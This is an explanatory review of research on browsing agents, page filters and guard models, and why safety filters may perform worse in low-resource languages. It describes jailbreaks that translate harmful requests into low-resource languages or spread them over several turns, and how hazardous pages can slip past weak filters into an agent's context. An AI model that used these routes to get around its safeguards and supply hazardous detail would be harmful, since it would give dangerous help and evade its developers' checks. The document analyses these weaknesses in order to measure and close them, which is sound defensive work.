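# Browsing agents, hazardous web pages and the languages safety filters read poorly

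## What a page filter does and where language enters

A browsing agent is a language model with tools for searching the web and fetching pages. When a user asks for something recent, or something the model cannot answer from memory, the agent finds pages and adds their text to the model's *context*. The context also contains the user's request, and the model uses all of this text to write its reply. Search assistants, research tools and customer-support systems now work this way. A small part of what such an agent can fetch is hazardous because it contains technical detail or instructions that would help someone do serious harm. A *page filter* checks each fetched page before it enters the context and blocks those it classifies as hazardous.

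A page filter that catches nearly everything hazardous in English may catch less in a language for which it had little training text. How much this matters depends on the other steps between the user's request and the agent's reply, because the language can change several times along the way.

### From request to answer

In a hypothetical case, a user writes in Portuguese to ask how a town should disinfect its water supply after a flood. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, perhaps in English because English pages are plentiful, and the search returns three pages in English, one in Spanish and one in Indonesian. The page filter checks all five, the pages that pass enter the model's context, and the model answers in Portuguese. The request, the pages and the answer can all be in different languages, and the query may be in yet another that the user never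 sees.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, divide this path into query formulation, document retrieval, context augmentation (the page text going into the prompt) and response generation. The same three researchers wrote a follow-up about language, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which separates two points where a harmful request can stop. The model may decline to retrieve, or it may retrieve and then decline to help. They call the decision to retrieve *tool admission*. With the request and the filter added, the steps look like this:

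| Step | Safeguard that can act there | Language of the text it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Guard model on the user's message | Request language |
| Tool admission | The model's own refusal | Request language |
| Search query | Check on the query | Whatever language the model chose for it |
| Page | Blocklist of sites | Hardly any, since an address carries little text |
| Filter | Page filter | Page language |
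| Context | The model's own safety training | A mixture of request and page languages |
| Answer | Guard model on the reply | Answer language, with the request alongside |

An agent often repeats this loop, following a link or searching again after reading something, and each round adds pages for the filter to check.

Nawal and colleagues observe that developers have concentrated on constraining unsafe queries and filtering finished answers, and that the field understands the steps in between less well. A *guard model* is a separate classifier, usually a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe for another model. The usual definitions of guards also leave out the middle steps. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) define an input guard as a function that labels the query *x*, and an output guard as a function that labels the pair (*x*, *y*),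 where *y* is the model's response. In the arrangement they treat as normal, neither function receives the retrieved document *d*. A developer who wants *d* checked has to add a page filter, which is another function that labels *d*. It can be a guard model or a simpler rule.

Agent guards judge the agent's next action. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) distinguishes the trusted channel that such a guard reads (the user's request) from the untrusted one (web pages, files, tool outputs). A good deal of research deals with prompt injections, which are commands planted in a page to hijack the agent, and these arrive through the untrusted channel. A page that only gives hazardous information contains no command, so a defence that looks for commands will miss it.

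### Why removing the knowledge leaves a job for the filter

A developer might try to avoid these problems through *knowledge removal*, which means keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold whatever the model knows without looking it up. Developers can filter the training data or use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase what the model has already learned. Most frontier laboratories do at least basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

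For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an ordinary corpus and some on a corpus filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the main training documents, and a small classifier selected which of the rest to drop. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list had caught. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one of the two question formats that tested the missing knowledge, and the team saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted learning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood.

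The team then had another language model write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract in hand. In the closed-book test, a model got only the question. In the open-book test, it also got the passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered baseline. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to use them when a page supplies them.

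Circuit-breaking, another method the team tried, did make the models worse at these questions even when they were given the passage. It trains a model so that hazardous material scrambles its internal activations. This defense failed when the team combined the open-book test with fine-tuning on the hazardous subject.

The experiment was a fairly mild test. Its questions were harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, picking one of four answers is far from carrying out a plan, and the models lacked the instruction training that makes an assistant usable. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, the person could have searched for it directly, so the model adds little. But a person who cannot read the page gains more from an agent that can, although free machine translation narrows the difference.

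Later work has made removal harder to undo but does not address this gap. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) mixed ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. For a model of one billion parameters, relearning medical text to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. That result measures how much training it takes to put knowledge back into the weights, but a model can use a passage in its context without relearning it.

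A page filter does less for a model that still has the hazardous knowledge. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues found that even pages arguing against a harmful act raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with answering without a page. They also found that the harmful content came from the model and that the page triggered it. A page filter would rightly pass such a page. The case for the filter is therefore clearest where a developer has also removed the knowledge from the model, since hazardous pages are then the main way for it to come back.

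### Scoring a filter

*Recall* is the share of hazardous items that a classifier flags. The *miss rate*, which She and colleagues report as the false negative rate, is one minus recall. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. A developer can usually raise recall by lowering the score at which the filter flags a page, but the filter then flags more harmless pages too. Recall and the false positive rate can each mislead when reported alone. A filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, which is why *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only among guard models with recall of at least 0.5.

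Many papers summarize performance with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous. F1 is useful for ranking guard models but less useful here, because two filters with the same F1 can miss quite different shares of the hazardous items.

False positives matter a lot for a page filter because nearly all the pages it reads are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fetches 1,000 pages, five of them hazardous. A filter with a 2% false positive rate would block about 20 harmless pages and catch at most five hazardous ones. Losing those harmless pages makes the agent worse at its job, which gives the developer a constant reason to loosen the filter.

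A filter that catches most hazardous pages can still miss at least one in most searches that return several. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a search returns five hazardous pages and the filter checks each one with recall *r*. If the misses are independent, the filter catches all five with probability *r*⁵, so at least one passes with probability 1 − *r*⁵. That probability is about 23% at recall 0.95 and about 83% at recall 0.70.

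That sum depends heavily on the assumption that the filter's misses are independent, which is almost certainly false. Five pages that answer one query share a topic, a vocabulary and often a language, and some may have copied from each other, so whatever makes the filter miss one will tend to make it miss the others. In the extreme case, the filter catches all five or none, and the chance of a leak drops to the miss rate for a single page, 5% or 30%. Leaks are then rarer but larger, so the average number of hazardous pages that pass stays the same (1.5 out of five at recall 0.70).

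Reality presumably lies between these extremes, and an average can hide large differences between topics. If recall is 0.95 on half of all topics and 0.45 on the other half, it still averages 0.70. If misses are independent within each topic, the overall chance of a leak is about 60%, but it is 98% for a user whose question falls in the weak half.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found errors clustered in roughly this way. When they translated only the users' requests, a few long instructions accounted for most of the changed verdicts. Translating one instruction raised the share of its steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. This is only indirect evidence about missed pages, because the guard became too strict and the translated text was a request rather than a page, but it still counts against treating errors as independent.

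### What counts as a low-resource language

A *low-resource language* is one with little text available for training. The cut-off for "little" is a convention. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, because that archive was the main training data for GPT-3. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Many later studies use the same cut-offs.

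The cut-offs between high-, medium- and low-resource languages are somewhat arbitrary. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists shares for the official languages of the European Union. English (43.8%), German (5.3%) and Czech (1.03%) all count as high-resource, though Czech only just does. Estonian is medium at 0.13% and Latvian low at 0.09%, but it would be surprising if that difference made a classifier behave very differently on the two. A language can also change class. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and puts Bengali in the medium group, but the older MultiJail test set, which it also lists, classes Bengali as low.

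Other studies use different measures of a language's resources. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) sets its threshold at 0.1% of websites and notes that no universal cut-off exists. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose their languages from a 2020 taxonomy based on amounts of labelled and unlabelled data, which *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) calls a useful oversimplification. Nawal and colleagues use the amount of text each language has in mC4, a multilingual web corpus with 2,733 billion tokens of English, 39 billion of Chinese and 0.09 billion of Igbo. Their higher-resource group includes Chinese, although it has only about a seventieth as much text as English.

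All of these are proxies for how much of each language a particular model trained on. They describe the web or a corpus taken from it. Developers rarely publish the training amounts, and Nawal and colleagues say these are unknown for their models. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tried to estimate them by having models generate 100,000 sequences from an empty prompt and counting the languages in the output. For Llama 2, whose developer did publish figures, the estimated and reported rankings agreed well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes).

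Researchers have concluded that English makes up a much larger share of open-weight models' training data than of Common Crawl, where it is about 40%. For Llama 2, the published share is around 90%. A language with 1% of the web may therefore have much less than 1% of a model's training data. Four models scored between 9 and 16 points lower on grade-school mathematics problems in Russian than on the same problems in English, even though Russian is second only to English in Common Crawl. For a guard model, it is also unknown which languages its developer covered in the safety examples used to turn a general model into a classifier.

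### A small filter in front of a large model

A page filter has to run on everything the agent fetches, which favours small models. The open guard models that *BabelSafe* compares range from 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, and the agent may be far larger. Size seems to matter more outside English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found significant losses of recall only in guards below 10 billion parameters, while the strongest models, used as guards, shifted by about a point at most. Nawal and colleagues found a similar gap between small and large models in understanding requests in lower-resource languages.

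A small filter may thus understand a language less well than the large model it protects. If the filter has recall *r* in some language and the model can make use of a fraction *c* of the hazardous pages that reach it, then roughly (1 − *r*) × *c* of the hazardous pages in that language both pass and get understood. With invented numbers, recall of 0.95 and full comprehension give 5%. Recall of 0.70 and comprehension of 0.90 give 27%. Recall of 0.30 with comprehension of 0.10 gives only 7%, because a model that cannot read a page gains little from it. On this reckoning low recall is most serious where the model's comprehension holds up after the filter's has failed, and the rarest languages need not be the worst. (The product also assumes that the agent finds such pages in the first place.)

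Despite the gap in size, a small classifier might work as a filter in a language it otherwise handles badly, because recognising that a page is hazardous is easier than following its instructions.

Researchers differ on how serious the asymmetry is. Some hold that safeguards weaken outside English, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that non-English safeguards lagged slightly in testing, though unevenly across types of harm. Others think multilingual training can close the gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) supports this view by arguing that a guard model strong in English can fail in other languages simply because its training never exercised its decision boundary there. Nawal and colleagues give reason to doubt that the page's language is the main concern. In their experiments, translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers,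 but changing the language of the request or the answer had an effect.

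## The case that safeguards weaken outside English

The argument that safeguards weaken outside English starts with how developers train models. A language model learns from web text in many languages, but it later learns to refuse harmful requests from a far smaller set of examples, mostly in English. On this view, it can therefore be capable in languages where its safeguards are weak. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety training in other languages as rare and limited to a few with plenty of text. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of guard models, which often learn from data in high-resource languages.

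### Mismatched generalization

Researchers call this *mismatched generalization*. A model generalizes when it applies what it learned in training to new inputs, and the generalization is mismatched when its abilities carry over to more kinds of input than its safety behaviour does.

A model's main training data includes some text in languages such as Swahili. The model can often answer in Swahili with facts that appeared only in its English data, because it stores much of what it knows in a form that several languages share. This is called cross-lingual transfer. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, nearly all of them in English. This safety training does not directly reward refusals in Swahili, so they also depend on transfer. The model has to represent a Swahili request much as it represents the English ones, or the request will not trigger the same refusal. If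 the model's abilities transfer but its refusals do not, it will understand the harmful request and help with it.

The argument needs both halves, so it applies to languages that the model reads fairly well and that its safety training hardly touched.

The guard model that screens web pages is separate from the agent that acts on them. If the guard model cannot understand a page, it still has to return a label, and if it falls back on "safe", the page reaches the agent. Most studies test whether models refuse requests, so their findings apply only loosely to page filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers around them or both, and it recommends testing the two separately.

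### What the jailbreak studies now support

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4's safeguards failed far more often in low-resource languages than in English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translating a single request no longer worked well on newer models, but that conversations over several turns still did, including in English.

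The 2023 result came close to demonstrating mismatched generalization directly, since the language was what changed. If translation alone now has little effect, refusal seems to carry over to other languages for plain requests, whether because developers added safety data in more languages or because transfer improved. A weakness that also appears in English is a general weakness of safety training and is little evidence of a problem specific to language. The models in the newer study are no longer current either, so safeguards outside English could now be stronger or weaker than it found.

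Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that the direction of the gap between English and other languages varies by model. They collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations (models with particular sampling settings). GPT models often failed most in a low-resource language, as the older work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English: all 16 from the Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. On a second test set, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, with more from GPT and fewer from Grok than on the first.

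A model might look safe in Bengali because it did not understand the request. The team checked this for Grok and attributed only 2.2% of responses to incomprehension. Correcting for these responses changed the failure rates by less than 1%. The evidence that models' own refusals are generally less reliable outside English is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. The evidence on guard models is more worrying.

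### Guard models in African languages

Abdullahi and colleagues built UbuntuGuard to test guard models in ten African languages. They started with English questions from a project involving 155 specialists in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how an assistant should behave. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either kept to the policy or broke it. A guard model must read the policy and the conversation and decide whether the assistant kept to the policy. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and the final test set has 2,307 policy-conversation pairs.

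The team ran the test in three settings. In the English baseline, the policy and the conversation are both in English. In the cross-lingual setting, only the conversation is in an African language, and in full localization the policy is too. The cross-lingual setting is the closest to a page filter, since a developer would probably write the filter's rules once, in English, and apply them to whatever text the agent fetches. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for the eight guard models:

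| Guard model | English baseline | Cross-lingual | Full localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

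On average, the guards lose 16 points when only the conversation is in another language and another three when the policy is too. Results vary widely between guards. NeMoGuard almost entirely stops working, while PolyGuard, one of the guards built for many languages, scores slightly higher outside English. The first five guards in the table apply a fixed list of harms and cannot accept a new policy, which probably explains why most of them did poorly even in English. Seven general-purpose models, prompted to do the same job, scored between 94 and 99 in English and between 69 and 88 in the cross-lingual setting.

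Recall matters most for a page filter, but an F1 score only narrows it to a range. The best cross-lingual F1 among the guards, 84.9, is consistent with a recall anywhere from 74%, if every flag was correct, to 100%, if every error was a false alarm. NeMoGuard scored 1.8, which means it caught about 1% of the violations unless almost all of its few flags were wrong.

Abdullahi and colleagues found that most models missed more violations in localized text, but that PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the most in English. CultureGuard's F1 still fell by 17 points in the cross-lingual setting and by 20 in full localization. If it missed fewer violations in those settings, the drop must come from false alarms. As a page filter, it would then block too many harmless African-language pages, whereas the view that safeguards weaken outside English predicts that it would let too many harmful pages through.

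Error rates also varied considerably among the African languages. Across the models the team compared by language, rates ranged from 19% (in Swahili) to 41% in the cross-lingual setting, and from 24% to 44% in full localization. The 44% is a rough figure because it comes from a language with only 39 test pairs.

### Guard models in Southeast Asian languages

In Southeast Asia the measured gap is smaller. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guards in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, with an English version of every item for comparison. The public set has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, and native speakers wrote or checked all the Southeast Asian text. Only one of its three parts consists of prompts that native speakers wrote from scratch. The team scored guards by AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against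 recall as the threshold for flagging moves. A perfect classifier scores 100. The losses below are average points of AUPRC, from English to the Southeast Asian languages:

| Part of the benchmark | Where the text comes from | Loss on prompts | Loss on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | English safety datasets, machine-translated, then edited by speakers | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| In the wild | Prompts by native speakers on local topics, in both languages | 6.1 | No responses in this part |
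| Content generation | Requests for locally harmful content, written in English and translated professionally | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The better guards lost less than this. On general prompts, Qwen3Guard (8B) fell from 94.1 in English to 90.6, and Llama Guard 3 (8B) from 93.9 to 90.4. Size seems to matter, as it did for the agent guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested. The half-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard fell from 91.3 to 75.8, while a larger version fell only from 92.2 to 85.2. A developer who picks the smallest guard to save money may get the largest language gap.

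AUPRC summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds, but a working filter uses only one, and its recall there can be much worse than the AUPRC suggests. On general responses, Llama Guard 3 (8B) scored 92.1 in English and 86.8 in the Southeast Asian languages. Yet Tasawong and colleagues found that it labelled as safe 41% of the harmful responses that followed harmful prompts. Part of the problem is the threshold, which is usually 0.5, although F1 for this guard and for ShieldGemma (9B) peaked near 0.1. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed responses but cause more false alarms.

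The same guard got over 99% of cases wrong when a harmful response followed a harmless prompt. This matters for page filters because an innocent question can also turn up a hazardous page. However, the 99% should not be read as a miss rate for clearly hazardous text. The team had a third label, "sensitive", for culturally contested text, and it counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, so many of these pairs are probably borderline cases in which both the prompt and the response were sensitive.

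### Checking guards against human readers

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) is mainly about transferring safety from an English model to models for other languages. Shin and Hwang scored their results with two guards and checked both against human labels on the answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on 100% of the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma 3 (27B), a general model given Llama Guard's instructions, matched them on 88% in Korean, 80% in Bengali, 76% in Telugu and 64% in Swahili.

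With only 50 answers per language, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval around the 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, and a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The drop from Korean to Swahili is too large to be chance, but the true rates for Bengali and Swahili could be closer than the measured ones.

The figures are also accuracies, so they count misses and false alarms alike. An accuracy of 70% on 50 answers means 15 errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 50 answers were harmful. Recall would be 25% if all 15 errors were misses and 100% if all were false alarms. Shin and Hwang's main results suggest that the two guards err in different directions. When the same Llama model answered in Swahili, Qwen3Guard rated 14.7% of answers unsafe and the Gemma-based guard rated 55.9% unsafe. In Korean, the figures were 36.1% and 37.8%. At least one guard must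 be badly wrong in Swahili. Qwen3Guard's low figure suggests that it misses many unsafe answers there, but the Gemma-based guard agreed with the human readers even less often and may flag too many.

The comparison with Korean is also not quite fair. The human readers worked from GPT-5's Korean translations of the answers. Translation can tidy up garbled text, so the guards may have had a harder text to read than the humans did in Swahili, while in Korean both read much the same text.

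### Models' own safeguards

Tests of the models themselves give this view milder support. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports a joint exercise in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human readers judged each answer and found an average of 85.1% acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English.

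The exercise describes this as lagging slightly, which understates the gap at the upper end of the range. For example, a fall from 90% acceptable to 78% would more than double the share of unacceptable answers. Other factors also mattered, sometimes more than language. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the two models differed by up to 31 points on a category of harm. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The results come from a single run per language and few human readers, and both models are now old.

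Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for mismatched generalization inside the models. They used Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method relies on earlier findings that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Average the activations for harmful English prompts, subtract the average for safe ones, and the difference is a vector *e*, the English refusal direction. The same subtraction for another language gives a vector *t*. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is then

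(*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*)

The share is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language shift the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. It is zero if the shift is at right angles to that direction and negative if the shift is in the opposite direction. Literal translations retained less than 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language with reported scores, and the share was negative in six of those 11. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

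Low retention looks like strong support for the view, but poor comprehension could also explain it. A model that does not understand a prompt will not recognize it as harmful, and native speakers who read the outputs found that most of the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly. Low retention would then mean that safeguards weakened along with language ability. The team has only one example of safeguards failing while ability remained, in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

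The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The model splits Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the measurements. The study also lacked a suitable control language, because models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages. In effect, the study shows that English safety training did not spread to these languages in small models. Larger models, or ones with some safety training in the language, could behave differently.

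The team also trained a simple classifier on the English activations and applied it to the other languages. In Mistral, the classifier rated harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence, even though those prompts did not line up with the refusal direction at all. A model's activations may therefore contain information that a filter could use to detect harmful prompts in a language where the model itself does not refuse them.

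### How much of the gap is real

Bad translation, cultural content and unreliable judges could each produce an apparent language gap.

Clumsy translation explains little of the gap between guards' performance in English and in Southeast Asian languages. In SEA-SafeguardBench, the best check on this, guards lost 6.1 points on prompts that native speakers wrote and 5.7 on prompts that began as machine translations. If translation caused the gap, the loss should have been smaller on the native speakers' prompts.

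Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models with a statistical method borrowed from educational testing. They treated each model as a pupil and each prompt as an exam question, and they modelled the chance of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The first bracket holds the model's general safety, θ, and an adjustment for its safety in that language, δ. The second holds the difficulty of the prompt in English, β, the difficulty of the language as a whole, γ, and any extra difficulty that prompt has in that language, τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, which poor translations should raise, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.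 *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the cost of safety training across six languages, likewise found that differences in translation quality were far too small to explain the differences in cost.

Poor translation is harder to rule out as an explanation for UbuntuGuard's results. A native speaker checked 20 translated pairs in each of just four languages, and an automatic score covered the rest. Before the team dropped the worst translations, average scores in the ten languages ranged from 92 to 98 out of 100 for conversations and from 43 to 95 for policies. The cross-lingual results, which keep the policy in English, are therefore more trustworthy than the fully localized ones. But even in the cross-lingual results, the language in which the guards made the most errors had one of the highest translation scores, about 97 for its conversations, and no native speaker checked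 it. Either the guards are weak in that language, or the automatic score does not reliably separate good translations from bad in it.

Poor translation can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. It accounted for some of the low rates of harm in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*.

Cultural content makes a guard's job harder in English as well as in other languages. In SEA-SafeguardBench, scores on prompts fell by 36.4 points in English and 36.2 in the local languages when the test moved from general harms to content that is harmful only by local norms. Part of that fall is an artefact of the metric, because AUPRC tends to drop when fewer of the items are harmful, and this part of the benchmark has many prompts that the team labelled sensitive and counted as safe. UbuntuGuard also suggests that culture doesn't explain the weaker results outside English.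 Its English baseline already contains the African subject matter, and seven general-purpose models scored 94 or more on it, so their losses in the other settings came from language or translation. Culture probably matters even less for pages of hazardous technical detail, which depend less on local taboos than a fake news story does.

Unreliable judges are the most serious of the three problems for studies that use one model to grade another. In the joint testing exercise, the model judge and the human readers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. High disagreement was not limited to languages with little training text, since Japanese and Mandarin have plenty. In many of the disagreements, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The exercise's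 safety figures avoid this problem because they use the human labels.

Other studies report much better agreement, but some of it was measured on machine translations. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports over 97% agreement between GPT-4o and human readers, who read the answers in English machine translation. This shows that the labels are consistent once the text is in English, but not how well GPT-4o reads the original. Zhang and colleagues used native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and Google Translate for the other languages, and still found substantial agreement.

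The two large guard benchmarks are less exposed to this. In SEA-SafeguardBench, people approved or assigned the labels. In UbuntuGuard, the label comes from how the conversation was made, so a labelling mistake would carry over from English into every translation. Such mistakes would lower a guard's scores in all the languages and would be unlikely to create a gap between English and the rest.

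## The case that multilingual filters can close the gap

Many of the guards that did badly in those tests were trained mainly on English data, so their errors could come from gaps in that data rather than from any inherent difficulty in judging text in other languages. If so, the fix is fairly simple, because a developer can retrain a guard model without changing the agent it protects. Retraining a small guard also takes little compute. The smaller version of HaloGuard, an open guard model covering 46 languages, has 0.8 billion parameters and took eight hours to train on two graphics processors.

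*HaloGuard 1.0* also gives some direct evidence that training data is the cause. In early tests, the guard missed harmful prompts far more often in translation than in English, which the developers attributed to a lack of harmful examples in the other languages. One early design added translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones. Non-Latin text in the training data was then nearly always harmful, so the guard learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. To address both problems, the developers translated both harmful and harmless prompts.

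A guard can reach high recall by flagging most content in a given language, and the false positive rate is hard to find in several of the studies below.

### Training on translated safety data

The most direct method is to translate English examples that have safety labels and keep the labels. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swedish and Thai. Its training set has 1.91 million examples, of which about 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and 0.43 million come from real conversations between people and chatbots. The team fine-tuned three general models on this set, with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The resulting guards take a request and a reply and classify each as harmful or harmless.

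A translated example can keep its English label only if the translation preserves the meaning. To check this, the team asked people to review 50 examples in each of 16 languages. The reviewers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so translation does little damage to the labels in these languages. The labels themselves are debatable, because reviewers agreed much less with each other about whether a given text was harmful (0.46).

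On PolyGuardPrompts, the team's own test of 29,000 translated examples, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87.1 for detecting harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0 and DuoGuard, another multilingual guard, scored 62.6. For harmful replies, PolyGuard scored 74.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 65.7. The half-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored nearly as high as the larger one on requests (83.8) but much lower on replies (66.8).

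Kumar and colleagues also ran their guards on four older test sets, each with an English and a multilingual version, and included OpenAI's and Google's moderation services. The table gives F1 in English, then in the other languages. For XSafety and MultiJail, the team used two sets of labels, which gave similar results, and the table shows one.

| Test set | PolyGuard (7B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | OpenAI moderation | Google moderation |
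|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxic text) | 91.3 → 83.2 | 48.5 → 44.9 | 87.5 → 74.1 | 90.4 → 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 → 69.5 | 78.7 → 74.0 | 74.4 → 68.1 | 59.6 → 53.9 |
| XSafety | 72.1 → 35.3 | 60.8 → 25.7 | 58.0 → 22.5 | 50.4 → 41.8 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 → 86.4 | 79.9 → 78.1 | 82.6 → 66.9 | 83.1 → 80.9 |

PolyGuard beats Llama Guard 3 outside English on three of the four sets. However, it loses more than Llama Guard 3 between English and the other languages on all four, though on two of them the difference is small. Multilingual training raised PolyGuard's scores everywhere without bringing the other languages level with English. For a page filter that is still most of what a developer wants, since the number of hazardous pages that pass in Korean depends on recall in Korean and not on how it compares with English. (The collapse on XSafety probably says something about the test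 set too, because every guard except Google's lost nearly half its score or more.)

The large lead on PolyGuardPrompts needs a discount, because that test and most of the training data are translations from the same source. The team retrained the 7-billion-parameter guard on only part of the data to see what each part contributed:

| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four older sets (average F1) |
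|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 |

Training on translations added 20 points on a test made of similar translations but nothing on the older sets. Part of PolyGuard's gain on its own benchmark therefore comes from familiarity with that kind of text. Removing the worst translations from the training data helped one of the two larger guards and hurt the other.

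PolyGuard looks weaker in tests on single languages. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 46% of a set of toxic tweets in Thai, one of its 17 training languages, while Aegis-Defensive, a guard built for English, caught 67%. On a Ukrainian set, PolyGuard caught 65% and Aegis-Defensive 63%, although PolyGuard had no safety training in Ukrainian. Both sets contain only toxic text, so Aegis-Defensive may have done better in Thai by flagging more text of every kind, including harmless text. Insults in tweets are also very different from hazardous technical detail.

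In an outside test of PolyGuard, *BabelSafe* found that it wrongly flagged 22% of simple harmless requests and 17% of harmless replies in 13 language settings. Both sets are harder to classify than ordinary web text because their harmless items deliberately resemble harmful ones. Even so, a filter with false positive rates anywhere near these would block far too many pages.

To address this problem, HaloGuard's developers wrote 46 policies and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories, then used language models to generate prompts for each one. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and vocabulary and differs only in purpose. Fire investigation, for example, shares most of its terms with arson. A guard trained on such pairs cannot succeed by looking for keywords. The developers translated both halves of each pair, which produced 1.26 million records,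 37% in English and 8% in seven African languages.

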